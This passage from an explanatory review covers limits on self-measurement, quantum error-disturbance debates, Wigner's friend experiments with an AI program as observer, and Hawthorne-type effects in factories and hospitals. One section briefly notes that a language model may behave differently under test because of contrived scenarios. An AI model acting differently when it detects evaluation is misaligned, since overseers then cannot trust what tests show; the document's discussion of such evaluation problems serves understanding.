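Dodig-Crnkovic uses the approach to reinterpret two puzzles. The first is entanglement, a quantum correlation between separated particles, which Dodig-Crnkovic treats as a structure in what observers can know and expect, with no physical link between the particles. The second is whether nature is continuous or made of discrete units, which is treated as a difference between two ways of organising information. The article is a review with no new data or theorems, and it makes no prediction that would distinguish these readings from their rivals. If every interaction counts as observation, it also faces Ahmed's objection that observation would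 then occur everywhere in nature. Dodig-Crnkovic and Elshatlawy and colleagues disagree over whether quantum systems can be observers, so these projects are still far from a shared definition.

### Why a part cannot register the whole

Some limits apply whichever definition of an observer is right, provided the observer is part of the system it observes. Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or at random.

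A simple example with a lamp and a memory shows why. The lamp is on or off, and the memory holds a 0 or a 1. Together they have four possible states, which are (0, off), (0, on), (1, off) and (1, on). The memory alone has only two states, and each occurs in two states of the whole system. If the memory holds a 1, the whole system could be in either (1, off) or (1, on), and nothing in the memory can determine which.

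A larger memory does not help, because it also makes the whole larger. A memory with four values belongs to a whole with eight states, so each value still fits two of them. In general, if the memory has *m* values and everything else has *n* states, the whole has *m* × *n* states, and each memory value fits *n* of them. Counting is not enough when the numbers are infinite, but the conclusion still holds, because two states of the whole that differ only outside the memory give the memory the same value.

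*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) sets out the argument in terms of two maps. A restriction map takes each state of the whole to the corresponding state of the observer. An inference map goes from the observer's state back to a state of the whole, and it can be ambiguous because several states of the whole may have the same restriction. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), at least two states of the whole share a restriction in any nontrivial case. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole.

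The theorem assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, that the observer's present state fixes what it knows about the present state of the system, and that all the states in question are possible. The last assumption matters in practice. Suppose the memory copies the lamp perfectly, so that only (0, off) and (1, on) ever occur. A 1 in the memory then reveals the state of the whole system. But the 1 would look the same if the copying had failed and the lamp were off, so reading the memory cannot confirm that the copying worked. Someone has to confirm that another way, for example by checking the wiring.

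Breuer concluded from the theorem that, in quantum physics, observers also cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer 1996) applies this to the puzzle of Wigner's friend, in which one observer is part of another's experiment. Self-measurement had seemed to offer an advantage, because a quantum automaton can predict and measure the values of two quantities that quantum theory treats as incompatible. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that the automaton still cannot know both values at once.

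### Questions that no device can answer

David Wolpert reached a different limit in *Physical limits of inference* (2008), which covers prediction and memory as well as observation. He defined an inference device as a pair of functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. One function gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it is to answer. The other gives its conclusion, which is always yes or no.

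A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, the device has a setup that makes it correctly answer whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history that contains the setup. To infer the colour of a light that may be red or green, a device needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Is it red?" and another that does the same for "Is it green?"

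Every device fails to infer at least one quantity, namely its own conclusion, which is either yes or no. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers "Is your conclusion no?" If it concludes yes, its conclusion is not no, so it should have concluded no. If it concludes no, it should have concluded yes. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

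Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Call the devices A and B, and let each ask about the other's answer:

| A's question | B's question | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Is B's answer yes? | Is A's answer yes? | Yes, if their answers match |
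| Is B's answer yes? | Is A's answer no? | No |
| Is B's answer no? | Is A's answer yes? | No |
| Is B's answer no? | Is A's answer no? | Yes, if their answers differ |

In the second row, A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so exactly one of them is wrong. The same is true in the third row. If each device chose its question by tossing a fair coin, the two could not average more than 75% correct.

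The proof uses no physical laws, so better engineering or new physics would not change its conclusion. It depends on Wolpert's strict definition of inference, which allows no error in any possible history, and on the independence of the setups. If the devices could never be set to the questions in the second and third rows together, both could always be right.

### General theories and outside observers

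Breuer and Wolpert rule out an observer that can determine everything about a world that includes itself, but a general theory of observers does not need such an observer. In *Observer Mechanics*, the map π usually merges many configurations into one premise, so observers usually lose information. Wolfram makes that loss the defining feature of an observer.

The theorems also limit knowledge of states, which is different from knowledge of laws. Someone could know every law governing the lamp and the memory without knowing whether the lamp is on. A theory might therefore be true of everything, including observers, even though no single observer could check it against every state of the world.

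Outside observation remains possible too. A second memory with four values could record all four states of the lamp and the first memory. It could not distinguish all sixteen states of the enlarged system, but an experimenter who only wanted to know about the lamp and the first memory would not need it to. Similarly, Wolpert's result allows A to infer B's conclusion as long as B does not also infer A's.

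Most experimenters want much less than a complete state. A doctor taking a temperature does not need to know the position of every molecule in the patient or the thermometer. Breuer's theorem also does not imply that observation disturbs anything. A memory can copy the lamp's state without changing the lamp and still be unable to distinguish all four states. Showing that a measurement must change its target requires a further argument from the physics of the particular interaction.

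## Whether measurement must disturb: the quantum case

Quantum physics limits how sharply two properties can both be defined, whether or not anyone measures them. It also limits how well a device can measure one property without disturbing another. The first limit is undisputed, but physicists argue about how to state the second. They also have no agreed explanation for why a measurement has a single definite outcome at all. People often conflate these three issues when they say that observing a thing changes it and give Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as the reason.

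### Measuring a spin twice

Neutrons and electrons have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. An experimenter can measure a neutron's spin along any direction, but gets only one of two results, +1 or −1 (in units of ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). Physicists call such particles spin-1/2.

Suppose an experimenter prepares 1,000 neutrons whose spin along the vertical axis, *z*, is +1. Measuring *z* gives +1 every time. If the experimenter measures spin along a horizontal axis, *x*, about 500 neutrons give +1 and 500 give −1. Measuring *z* afterwards then gives −1 for about half of them, although every neutron would have given +1 before. In quantum notation, the starting state is an equal combination, or superposition, of the two *x* states:

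|*z*+⟩ = (|*x*+⟩ + |*x*−⟩) / √2

By the Born rule, the probability of each *x* result is the square of its coefficient, (1/√2)² = 1/2. The measurement leaves the neutron in the *x* state that matches the result, and that state is an equal combination of the two *z* states.

We could calculate the original temperature in the thermometer example, but we can't recover the original *z* value here. Neutrons that started with *z* = −1 would also end up half +1 and half −1, so the final *z* results contain no information about the starting value. But measurement does not always disturb what it measures. If a neutron's *x* spin is already +1, an ideal *x* measurement gives +1 and leaves the neutron unchanged.

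The example also violates one of Curiel's conditions, that the target has a fixed value for the measurement to determine. On the textbook account, a neutron with *z* = +1 has no definite *x* spin until someone measures it.

### A limit on states

In 1929 Howard Robertson proved a general limit on how sharply two quantities, *A* and *B*, can be defined in the same state:

σ(*A*) σ(*B*) ≥ ½ |⟨*AB* − *BA*⟩|

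Here σ is the standard deviation of the results from many particles in that state, and the angle brackets indicate an average. *A* and *B* are operators, the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities in quantum theory. Their order can matter when they are multiplied, and the difference *AB* − *BA* is called the commutator. For position and momentum, the right-hand side is always ħ/2. For spin along *x* and *z*, it is the size of the average spin along the third axis, *y*. For neutrons with *y* = +1, the limit is therefore 1, and the product of the standard deviations equals it, because the *x* and *z* results each have a standard deviation of 1.

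Robertson's formula does not involve disturbance. To test it, an experimenter could prepare 2,000 neutrons in the same state, then measure *x* on half of them and *z* on the other half. In *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, Busch, Lahti and Werner (2013) stress that no particle in such a test undergoes both measurements, so neither measurement can affect the other. They call the kind of uncertainty the formula describes preparation uncertainty. Their main opponent, Ozawa, agrees in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance* that the formula limits how people can prepare particles and does not directly concern the accuracy of instruments.

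### Error and disturbance

Werner Heisenberg's original 1927 paper was about instruments. He imagined locating an electron with a gamma-ray microscope. Light of a shorter wavelength would show the electron's position more precisely but would also change its momentum more. Heisenberg suggested that the error in position multiplied by the disturbance to momentum was roughly Planck's constant, but he did not define the error or the disturbance exactly.

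Ozawa defined both. The error, ε(*A*), is the root-mean-square difference between the apparatus's output and the quantity *A*. The disturbance, η(*B*), is the root-mean-square change in *B*. With these definitions, the natural way to write Heisenberg's idea is

ε(*A*) η(*B*) ≥ ½ |⟨*AB* − *BA*⟩|

Ozawa showed that this is not always true, and proved a longer formula that is:

ε(*A*) η(*B*) + ε(*A*) σ(*B*) + σ(*A*) η(*B*) ≥ ½ |⟨*AB* − *BA*⟩|

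The added terms depend on how spread out *A* and *B* were before the measurement. The formula allows zero error or zero disturbance, but not both unless the right-hand side is zero.

The shorter formula fails for spin. Every result is +1 or −1, so the disturbance cannot be more than 2. An exact measurement has no error, so the product of error and disturbance is zero, even in a state where the formula's right-hand side is 1.

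Erhart, Sponar and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental demonstration of a universally valid error-disturbance uncertainty relation in spin-measurements*, tested both formulas with neutrons from a reactor in Vienna. The neutrons started with *z* = +1. The first apparatus was supposed to measure *x*, but the experimenters deliberately turned its direction by an angle φ towards *y*. A second apparatus then measured *y*. In theory the error is 2 sin(φ/2) and the disturbance to *y* is √2 cos φ, which gives these values:

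| Angle φ | Error in *x* | Disturbance to *y* | Their product | Ozawa's sum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 2.51 | 1 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The measurements agreed well with the theory. The product stayed below 1 throughout, while Ozawa's sum stayed above 1. Nobody can directly observe the difference between a neutron's *x* spin and the output of an apparatus that measures spin along another direction, so the experimenters calculated the error and disturbance from the results for neutrons prepared in four different states.

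Rozema, Darabi and colleagues (2012), in *Violation of Heisenberg's Measurement-Disturbance Relationship by Weak Measurements*, did a similar test on the polarisation of photons. To find out how much the apparatus had disturbed a photon, they needed information about the photon beforehand, but getting it could also disturb the photon. They therefore combined many weak measurements, each of which interacts so slightly with a photon that it reveals little on its own. The weak measurements and other imperfections still reduced the limit on the product of error and disturbance from its ideal value of 1 to 0.80, but the product was below 0.80 at every setting they tried, while Ozawa's formula held. Inoue and Ozawa (2020), in *Violation of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation by Stern-Gerlach measurements*, concluded that even the available data from Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach's 1922 spin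 experiment violate the shorter formula.

### Whether the experiments refuted Heisenberg

Busch and colleagues think Ozawa chose the wrong definitions. Ozawa's error and disturbance describe how an apparatus performs on one particular state. Busch and colleagues wanted figures that describe the apparatus itself, like the resolution a manufacturer advertises for a microscope. They imagine a laboratory testing the apparatus on particles whose positions are already known very precisely, and define the error as the largest root-mean-square deviation found for any of these particles. A similar test with known momenta gives the disturbance. They proved that, with these definitions, the position error multiplied by the momentum disturbance is always at least ħ/2.

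Their inequality holds even if the experimenter knows exactly how the apparatus works and uses that knowledge to undo some of the disturbance. Unlike with a voltmeter, no correction can remove all the disturbance.

A hypothetical apparatus shows why the choice of definition matters. It measures *x* exactly and then resets every neutron's *z* spin to +1. Ozawa's error in *x* and disturbance to *z* are both zero for neutrons that started with *z* = +1, but the apparatus reverses the *z* spin of every neutron that started with *z* = −1. Busch and colleagues would call the apparatus disturbing, because they consider a measurement non-disturbing only if it leaves every state unchanged.

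Ozawa replied in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) with models of position measurement that have no error and a finite disturbance for every input state. These models need not contradict the theorem. In a similar model in Ozawa's earlier paper, the disturbance grows with the starting value of the disturbed quantity, so it is finite for each input but has no upper limit across all inputs, and the worst case is infinite.

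In *Measurement Uncertainty* (2014), Busch, Lahti and Werner say that the two sides' mathematics does not conflict, because each side defines error and disturbance differently. They also object to calling the shorter formula Heisenberg's, since he never wrote it, and say the experiments only confirmed the failure of an inequality that nobody had claimed was true. That is a little unfair to the experimenters, since Rozema and colleagues had good reason to say that many physicists believed and taught something like that inequality.

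Others have proposed further definitions. Kosugi (2015), in *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance principle*, argues that Heisenberg meant the uncertainty in a particle's position just after the measurement, and that his relation always holds for that quantity. *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* (2026) continues the debate.

The better definition depends on the job. A buyer choosing a microscope for unknown specimens needs a worst-case figure, while an engineer whose source always produces the same state may prefer a figure for that state. Under either definition, no apparatus can measure one of two incompatible quantities perfectly in every state without ever disturbing the other.

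### Why there is an outcome at all

Both kinds of uncertainty relation concern the statistics of measurement results. They do not explain why a measurement has a result, a question known as the measurement problem.

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. While a system is isolated, its state changes smoothly and predictably. When someone measures it, the state jumps at random to one that matches the result, which physicists call collapse. The difficulty is that a measuring instrument is also a physical system, so the rule for isolated systems should apply to the instrument and its target together. Applied to the *x* measurement on a neutron with *z* = +1, it gives

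(|reads +⟩|*x*+⟩ + |reads −⟩|*x*−⟩) / √2

This state is entangled, meaning that neither the instrument nor the neutron has a definite state of its own. Yet anyone who looks at the instrument sees either + or −.

A large instrument constantly interacts with air and light, which suppresses the effects that would reveal a superposition. This process, called decoherence, explains why nobody notices superpositions of pointers. But it does not select one of the two readings, so it does not solve the measurement problem.

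In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined replacing the instrument with a person. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures the *x* spin and sees a result. Wigner, who is outside, applies the rule for isolated systems and assigns the friend a superposition of having seen + and having seen −. He found this absurd because it implied that the friend was in "suspended animation" until someone asked about the result. He concluded that conscious beings must play a special role and that the usual equations do not hold for them.

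Wigner could test this in principle, though nobody can carry out the test on a human being. If he had complete control over the laboratory, he could reverse everything that happened during the friend's measurement, including the friend's memory of it, and then measure the neutron's *z* spin. If the laboratory was in a superposition, reversing the process would restore the neutron's original state and *z* would be +1 every time. If the friend's measurement had collapsed the state, *z* would be +1 only half the time.

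### The Local Friendliness theorem

Even if the reversal always worked, someone could say that the friend had seen a definite result and then lost all trace of it. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, proved that this answer has a price. They called the following three assumptions Local Friendliness:

- **Absoluteness of observed events.** When an observer sees a result, that is a single fact for everyone.
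- **No superdeterminism.** Experimenters can choose what to measure independently of anything relevant that has already happened.
- **Locality.** Someone's choice of measurement does not affect the probability of a result too far away for light to reach in time.

They proved that if an experimenter can perform any quantum operation on an observer and the observer's surroundings, no theory that predicts the results correctly can keep all three.

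The simplest version involves one friend, Charlie, and two experimenters, Alice and Bob. Charlie and Bob each receive one particle from an entangled pair, and Charlie measures his. Alice then either asks Charlie what he saw and records the same result (setting 1), or reverses his measurement and measures the particle herself in another direction (setting 2). Bob, far away, measures his particle in one of two directions. All results are +1 or −1.

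Let ⟨*A*₁*B*₂⟩ be the average of Alice's result times Bob's when she uses setting 1 and he uses setting 2, and so on. Local Friendliness implies that

*S* = −⟨*A*₁*B*₁⟩ + ⟨*A*₁*B*₂⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₁⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

The proof starts with the runs in which Charlie saw +1. In these runs, Bob's average results for his two settings are *b*₁ and *b*₂, and Alice's average result when she reverses Charlie's measurement is *a*. When Alice instead asks Charlie what he saw, she also records +1, so the first two terms add up to *b*₂ − *b*₁. For two results that are always +1 or −1, the average product is at least 1 less than the absolute value of the sum of their averages. The next two terms therefore add up to at most 2 − |*a* + *b*₁| − |*a* + *b*₂|, which cannot be more than 2 − |*b*₁ − *b*₂|. Adding all the terms shows that *S* is at most 0. The same argument works for the runs in which Charlie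 saw −1.

Absoluteness means that Charlie's result exists even in runs where Alice erases it. The assumption of no superdeterminism means that he sees +1 equally often whatever Alice and Bob choose. Locality means that Bob's averages do not depend on Alice's setting, and Alice's do not depend on Bob's. Quantum theory nevertheless predicts that *S* can be as high as 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83.

The theorem resembles John Bell's theorem of 1964, but Bell's inequalities require an extra assumption, for example that something determines every result in advance. Many physicists respond to Bell by rejecting that assumption and keeping the others. Local Friendliness does not include it, so that response is unavailable. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review, explains that with more measurement settings, some results violate Bell's inequalities but are compatible with Local Friendliness.

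Okon (2022) concludes in *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems* that the theorem puts no significant constraint on the nature of reality.

### A photon's path as an observer

Bong and colleagues also ran an experiment, with one friend and three measurement settings on each side. They made pairs of photons with entangled polarisations. On each side, an optical device sent the photon along one of two paths, depending on its polarisation, and the path served as the friend. The experimenters read the friend's result by inserting a mirror that revealed which path the photon had taken. To reverse the friend's measurement, they removed the mirror, which let the paths recombine and erased the record, and then measured the polarisation in another direction.

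When the photons were strongly entangled, the results violated Local Friendliness inequalities. With weaker entanglement, they violated a Bell inequality but no Local Friendliness inequality, as the theory predicts.

The photon's path, which plays the friend in this experiment, records the polarisation only in the sense that it depends on it. The path is a property of the same photon, has no memory apart from that photon and cannot use the information. Bong and colleagues accept that most people would not count it as an observer, and they call the experiment a proof of principle. Someone who wants to keep Local Friendliness can therefore deny that Charlie was an observer. The setup also had loopholes familiar from early Bell experiments. The two sides were too close together, the detectors missed many photons, and the experimenters did not choose the settings at random for each pair.

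What the experiment shows therefore depends on what counts as observation. If any physical system that acquires information about another counts as observing it, Local Friendliness is false, unless one of the loopholes explains the result. If observation also requires memory, action or thought, the question is still open.

### An AI program as the friend

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, proposed a friend that would be harder to dismiss, an AI program with human-level abilities running on a quantum computer. They named it QUALL-E. The experiment would go as follows:

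1. People talk to the program until they are satisfied that it can think at least as well as they can.
2. The program, now cut off from everything else, observes one of a pair of entangled particles, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message.
3. Alice either reads the message or sends it back unread. If she sends it back, she has the computer run in reverse, which erases the thought, and then measures the particle herself.
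4. Bob measures the other particle far away, and they repeat the whole procedure many times.

Quantum theory predicts that the results would violate the same inequality. To avoid arguing about which systems are observers, Wiseman and colleagues replaced the original assumptions with four others. Local Agency combines locality and the free choice of settings. Physical Supervenience ties every thought to physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or processor. Ego Absolutism is the statement "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", which each reader is meant to apply to themselves. Friendliness extends the same degree of reality to the thoughts of any system at least as capable as the reader. If human-level AI and a large, fast quantum computer are both possible, at least one of the four must be false.

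They chose thoughts instead of consciousness because they considered thoughts easier to identify and less controversial. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that this works. He suspects that people treat each other's thoughts as real because they believe each other to be conscious, so cognitive ability alone may not justify Friendliness. He also argues that the proof needs a stronger assumption, which rules out different numbers of thinking agents at different stages of the experiment.

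The practical obstacles are enormous. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024) cites the proposal's estimate that the computer would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. A program that thought at human speed would take about a second to observe the particle and report, and Bob would have to be too far away for light to reach him in that time. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, gives the distance as at least that from the Earth to the Moon, which light crosses in about 1.3 seconds.

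Meanwhile, experimenters are testing friends that are more complicated than a photon's path. Zeng and colleagues found violations on quantum computers with larger friends, which they rated with a statistical measure of how observer-like a system is. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, instead gave the friend something to do. They ran four tiny programs on an IBM quantum computer, each of which recorded a result and then acted:

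| Program | What it did after recording the result | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Switched another qubit on or left it off, to match the result | 0.465 |
| Guessing | Predicted the result of a second measurement | 0.435 |
| Always-3/4 | Placed the same bet on a second measurement whatever the first result | 0.378 |
| Betting | Used the first result to decide how much to bet on the second | 0.306 |

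All four values are well above zero, the maximum Local Friendliness allows. Even the betting program was very simple, since it followed a rule the experimenters had worked out in advance. *S* fell as the programs became more complicated. Hardware noise could explain this, because more complicated programs need more operations, but the experiment could not rule out a separate effect of complexity. The whole experiment also took place on one chip, whereas to meet the locality condition, Alice and Bob would have had to be about 1.8 kilometres apart for the longest program.

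Laux and Cavalcanti say that the full experiment requires both AI and quantum computers, and that quantum computers are now much further from meeting its needs. They also allow that the violations might stop before experiments reach that stage, which would be evidence of new physics.

### What each interpretation counts as an observer

The main interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about what an observer is, and so about what to give up:

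| Interpretation | What an observer is | Response to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Whatever is on the classical side of a line between the target and the apparatus. The theory does not fix where the line goes. | Needs a rule for whether a friend in a sealed laboratory is on the classical side |
| Wigner in 1961 | A conscious being, for whom the usual equations fail. | Expects no violation with a conscious friend |
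| Objective collapse | Nothing special. Superpositions end by themselves before they become large enough to involve an observer. | Expects no violation with a real observer |
| Many worlds | A physical system whose state comes to depend on the target's. Every outcome happens, each in its own branch. | Gives up absoluteness |
| Relational | Any physical system that interacts with the target in the right way. The outcome is a fact relative to that system. | Gives up absoluteness |
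| QBism | An agent who uses quantum theory to form expectations. The outcome is that agent's experience. | Gives up absoluteness |
| Bohmian mechanics | An ordinary collection of particles, which always have definite positions. | Gives up locality |

Some physicists would instead give up the assumption that experimenters freely choose their measurement settings, but Bong and colleagues knew of no theory that does this and reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Wiseman and colleagues add that their theorem rules out the popular view that quantum theory needs no interpretation, because its proponents do not reject any of the theorem's assumptions.

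### Why people and AI models are a different case

Quantum disturbance does not explain why a driver slows down for a speed camera, partly because it is negligible for objects as large as people. Under the inequality of Busch and colleagues, the worst-case disturbance to an electron's speed is at least 580 kilometres per second when the electron is located to within a tenth of a nanometre. For a 70-kilogram person located to within a millimetre, the same bound is 7.5 × 10⁻³⁴ metres per second, a speed at which the person would have moved less than the width of a proton since the Big Bang.

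The causes also differ. A camera slows drivers down because they notice it and expect a fine, so a dummy camera can have this effect and a hidden working one need not. A neutron's *z* spin changes because of a physical interaction, whether or not anyone reads the result.

Language models on ordinary computers are further still from the quantum case. An engineer can copy such a model exactly, run both copies on the same input and record every number inside one of them without changing its answer. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading it generally changes it. If a model behaves differently in a test, the cause must be its input or circumstances, such as a contrived scenario, not the reading of its output. QUALL-E would be an exception during the experiment, because reading its memory would destroy the superposition.

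Even so, the dispute between Ozawa and Busch and colleagues illustrates how an instrument can look harmless for one input but harmful when judged across all inputs. Someone who says that a test does not affect a model's behaviour should likewise say whether they mean for the prompts in that test or for any prompt. The two spin measurements illustrate that order can matter, as it does when one question in a questionnaire influences the answer to the next. They also illustrate that a measurement can destroy the information needed to correct for its effects.

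In quantum theory, the commutator sets the minimum trade-off between error and disturbance. Psychology and AI evaluation have nothing like it, so researchers cannot use the comparison to calculate a minimum in those fields.

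## People and machines that respond to being tested

Taking someone's blood pressure can change it in two ways. The cuff squeezes an artery, and would do so even if the patient were asleep. This is a physical disturbance, like a thermometer cooling the water it measures. Some patients also get nervous in response to signs of a test, such as a doctor's white coat, so their blood pressure rises before the cuff touches them. These patients usually have lower readings at home, even though an automatic cuff squeezes just as hard there.

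Researchers can tell a disturbance from a response by removing the signs of a test while they go on measuring, or by leaving the signs in place and measuring nothing. A disturbance stops when the measuring stops, but a response continues for as long as the target detects the signs.

Responses are usually harder to correct than disturbances, because people's responses to a test can vary with the task, the setting and the observer. Blinding the observers, as Chadwick did in Vienna, does not help if the people they observe still know about the test.

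### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

Social scientists call a change in behaviour caused by being studied the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago. In 1924 the US National Research Council began testing there whether better lighting made workers more productive. In later textbook accounts, output rose every time the experimenters changed the lights, even when they restored the original poor lighting, because the workers were responding to attention rather than to light.

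Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the records of the plant's lighting experiments in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Nobody had properly analysed them before, and most experts thought they no longer existed. The records cover three rooms of women who assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. In the main experimental room, artificial light varied between 4 and 36 foot-candles, a unit based on the light a candle casts on a surface one foot away. In the last phase, the experimenters blacked out the windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 to 1.4 foot-candles, but kept it at the lowest level for only one day.

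The data from the Hawthorne factory don't show the famous jumps in output in response to lighting changes. The factory closed only on Sundays, so the experimenters changed the lights then and every change took effect on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and higher on Mondays. Comparing the days just before and after a change therefore shows a sharp rise, but Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

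The slower trends are also weaker evidence for the legend than they seem. In the first year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level in all three rooms, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, which fits the legend. But in the second round, the experimenters changed the lights in only one room, and output rose substantially in the others too. It fell in all three rooms the next summer, which suggests that people produced less in summer.

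Levitt and List did find hints of a smaller effect. After they allowed for weather, light and long-term trends, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them. This result came mainly from comparing the room where the experiments continued with the two where they had stopped. It disappeared when Levitt and List compared days only within the same room, month and year. That comparison would also hide an effect that built up slowly, so the question remains open. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the workers knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight. Even so, a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

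The factory ran further experiments on rest breaks and working hours until 1932, and the management theorist Elton Mayo made them famous. Levitt and List examined daily records from some of these experiments and again found little support for the legend. The results of the later experiments also had other obvious explanations, including workers' fear of losing their jobs in the Depression.

Levitt and List reject the common comparison between the Hawthorne effect and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because nothing guarantees that a Hawthorne effect will occur. Its presence and size depend on the circumstances, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

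### Watching patients more closely

A controlled trial normally cannot measure the effect of being in a trial, because the treatment and control groups both receive the extra attention. The difference between the groups may still be correct even if both do better than similar patients would in ordinary care. McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007), in *The Hawthorne Effect*, addressed this problem by varying how much attention patients received. In a trial of the herbal extract ginkgo on 176 people with dementia, they randomly assigned half to intensive follow-up, with assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months.

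Ginkgo had no detectable effect, but the intensity of follow-up did. At six months, patients who received intensive follow-up scored 2.0 points better than those who received minimal follow-up on a 70-point scale of cognitive problems (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). McCarney and colleagues note that standard dementia drugs produce about the same benefit in trials. But the intensive group rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower than the minimal group did, on a scale from 13 to 52. Their carers' ratings showed no difference.

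It is hard to say what changed. At six months the intensive group was taking the cognitive test for the fourth time and the minimal group for the second, so practice may have helped the intensive group, although the researchers used different word lists each time. McCarney and colleagues doubt that taking part in a study improves cognition. They suggest that the patients who had more visits may have become more honest about their difficulties or more aware of their diagnosis. If so, the attention changed their test scores and answers more than their underlying condition, which is a problem of construct validity.

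The result is also statistically fragile. The trial had three main outcomes, and the usual correction for this lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The two positive results had p-values of 0.037 and 0.032, so neither meets the corrected threshold. About a fifth of the patients were missing from the final analysis, and 26 people in the intensive group did not complete the planned visits, compared with 12 in the other group.

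### Whether there is a single Hawthorne effect

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all in health sciences. Twelve found some statistically significant evidence of it. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes had a combined odds ratio of 1.17, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. With an odds ratio of 1.17, a behaviour found in 50% of people would rise to 54%.

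The five randomised trials among these studies gave only 1.06, with an interval that included 1. Effects were larger in studies of being watched (1.21) than in studies of answering questions (1.07). The studies' methods and results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubted they all measured the same thing. A companion article, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), proposed its title as a broader term for the ways in which taking part in research can affect people.

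A French trial tested whether posters and leaflets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. They did not, but vaccination rose by about 3% in both arms of the trial while it fell in the surrounding district. This result prompted a newer review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 15 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 1.79 in the seven studies with weak evidence and 1.04 (interval 0.99 to 1.09) in the eight with stronger evidence.

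Part of the difference may come from Berkhout and colleagues' definition of the effect, which includes selection bias. This bias arises because people who agree to join a study differ from people who refuse. Volunteers might already be keener on vaccination, for example. Selection bias can mislead researchers, but it is not an observer effect, because nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Washing hands in front of an auditor

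The clearest evidence comes from hospitals. Infection-control auditors stand on a ward and record whether staff clean their hands when they should. Electronic dispensers can count how often people use soap or alcohol rub whether or not an auditor is there, so researchers can measure how the auditor's presence changes that number.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked auditors' movements for eight months in two hospital units and compared dispensers the auditors could see with dispensers out of their sight at the same time. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, studied two transplant wards to find out how long the effect lasts. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) compared mornings with and without an observer in the same rooms of a German intensive care unit.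 *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in São Paulo, used sensors to detect when staff should have cleaned their hands, which made it possible to calculate how often they did.

| Setting | Observer nearby | No observer nearby | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospital units | 3.75 uses per dispenser per hour | 1.48 | 2.5 |
| Two transplant wards | 9.86 uses per hour in the nearest room | 3.98 | 2.5 |
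| German intensive care unit | 3.9 uses per patient per hour | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| São Paulo intensive care unit | 64.7% of occasions | 40.3% | 1.6 |

The timing strongly suggests that the auditors caused the increase. In the first study, the dispensers recorded 1.50 uses an hour in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, and the rate rose only after the arrival. Vaisman and colleagues found that the effect was weaker further from the auditor and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. The São Paulo comparison is harder to interpret because the sensors ran day and night and the human observers did not.

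The effect was also specific. In the first study, hand cleaning rose in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. In the German unit, staff cleaned their hands more often while someone watched, but used about the same amount of hand rub each time.

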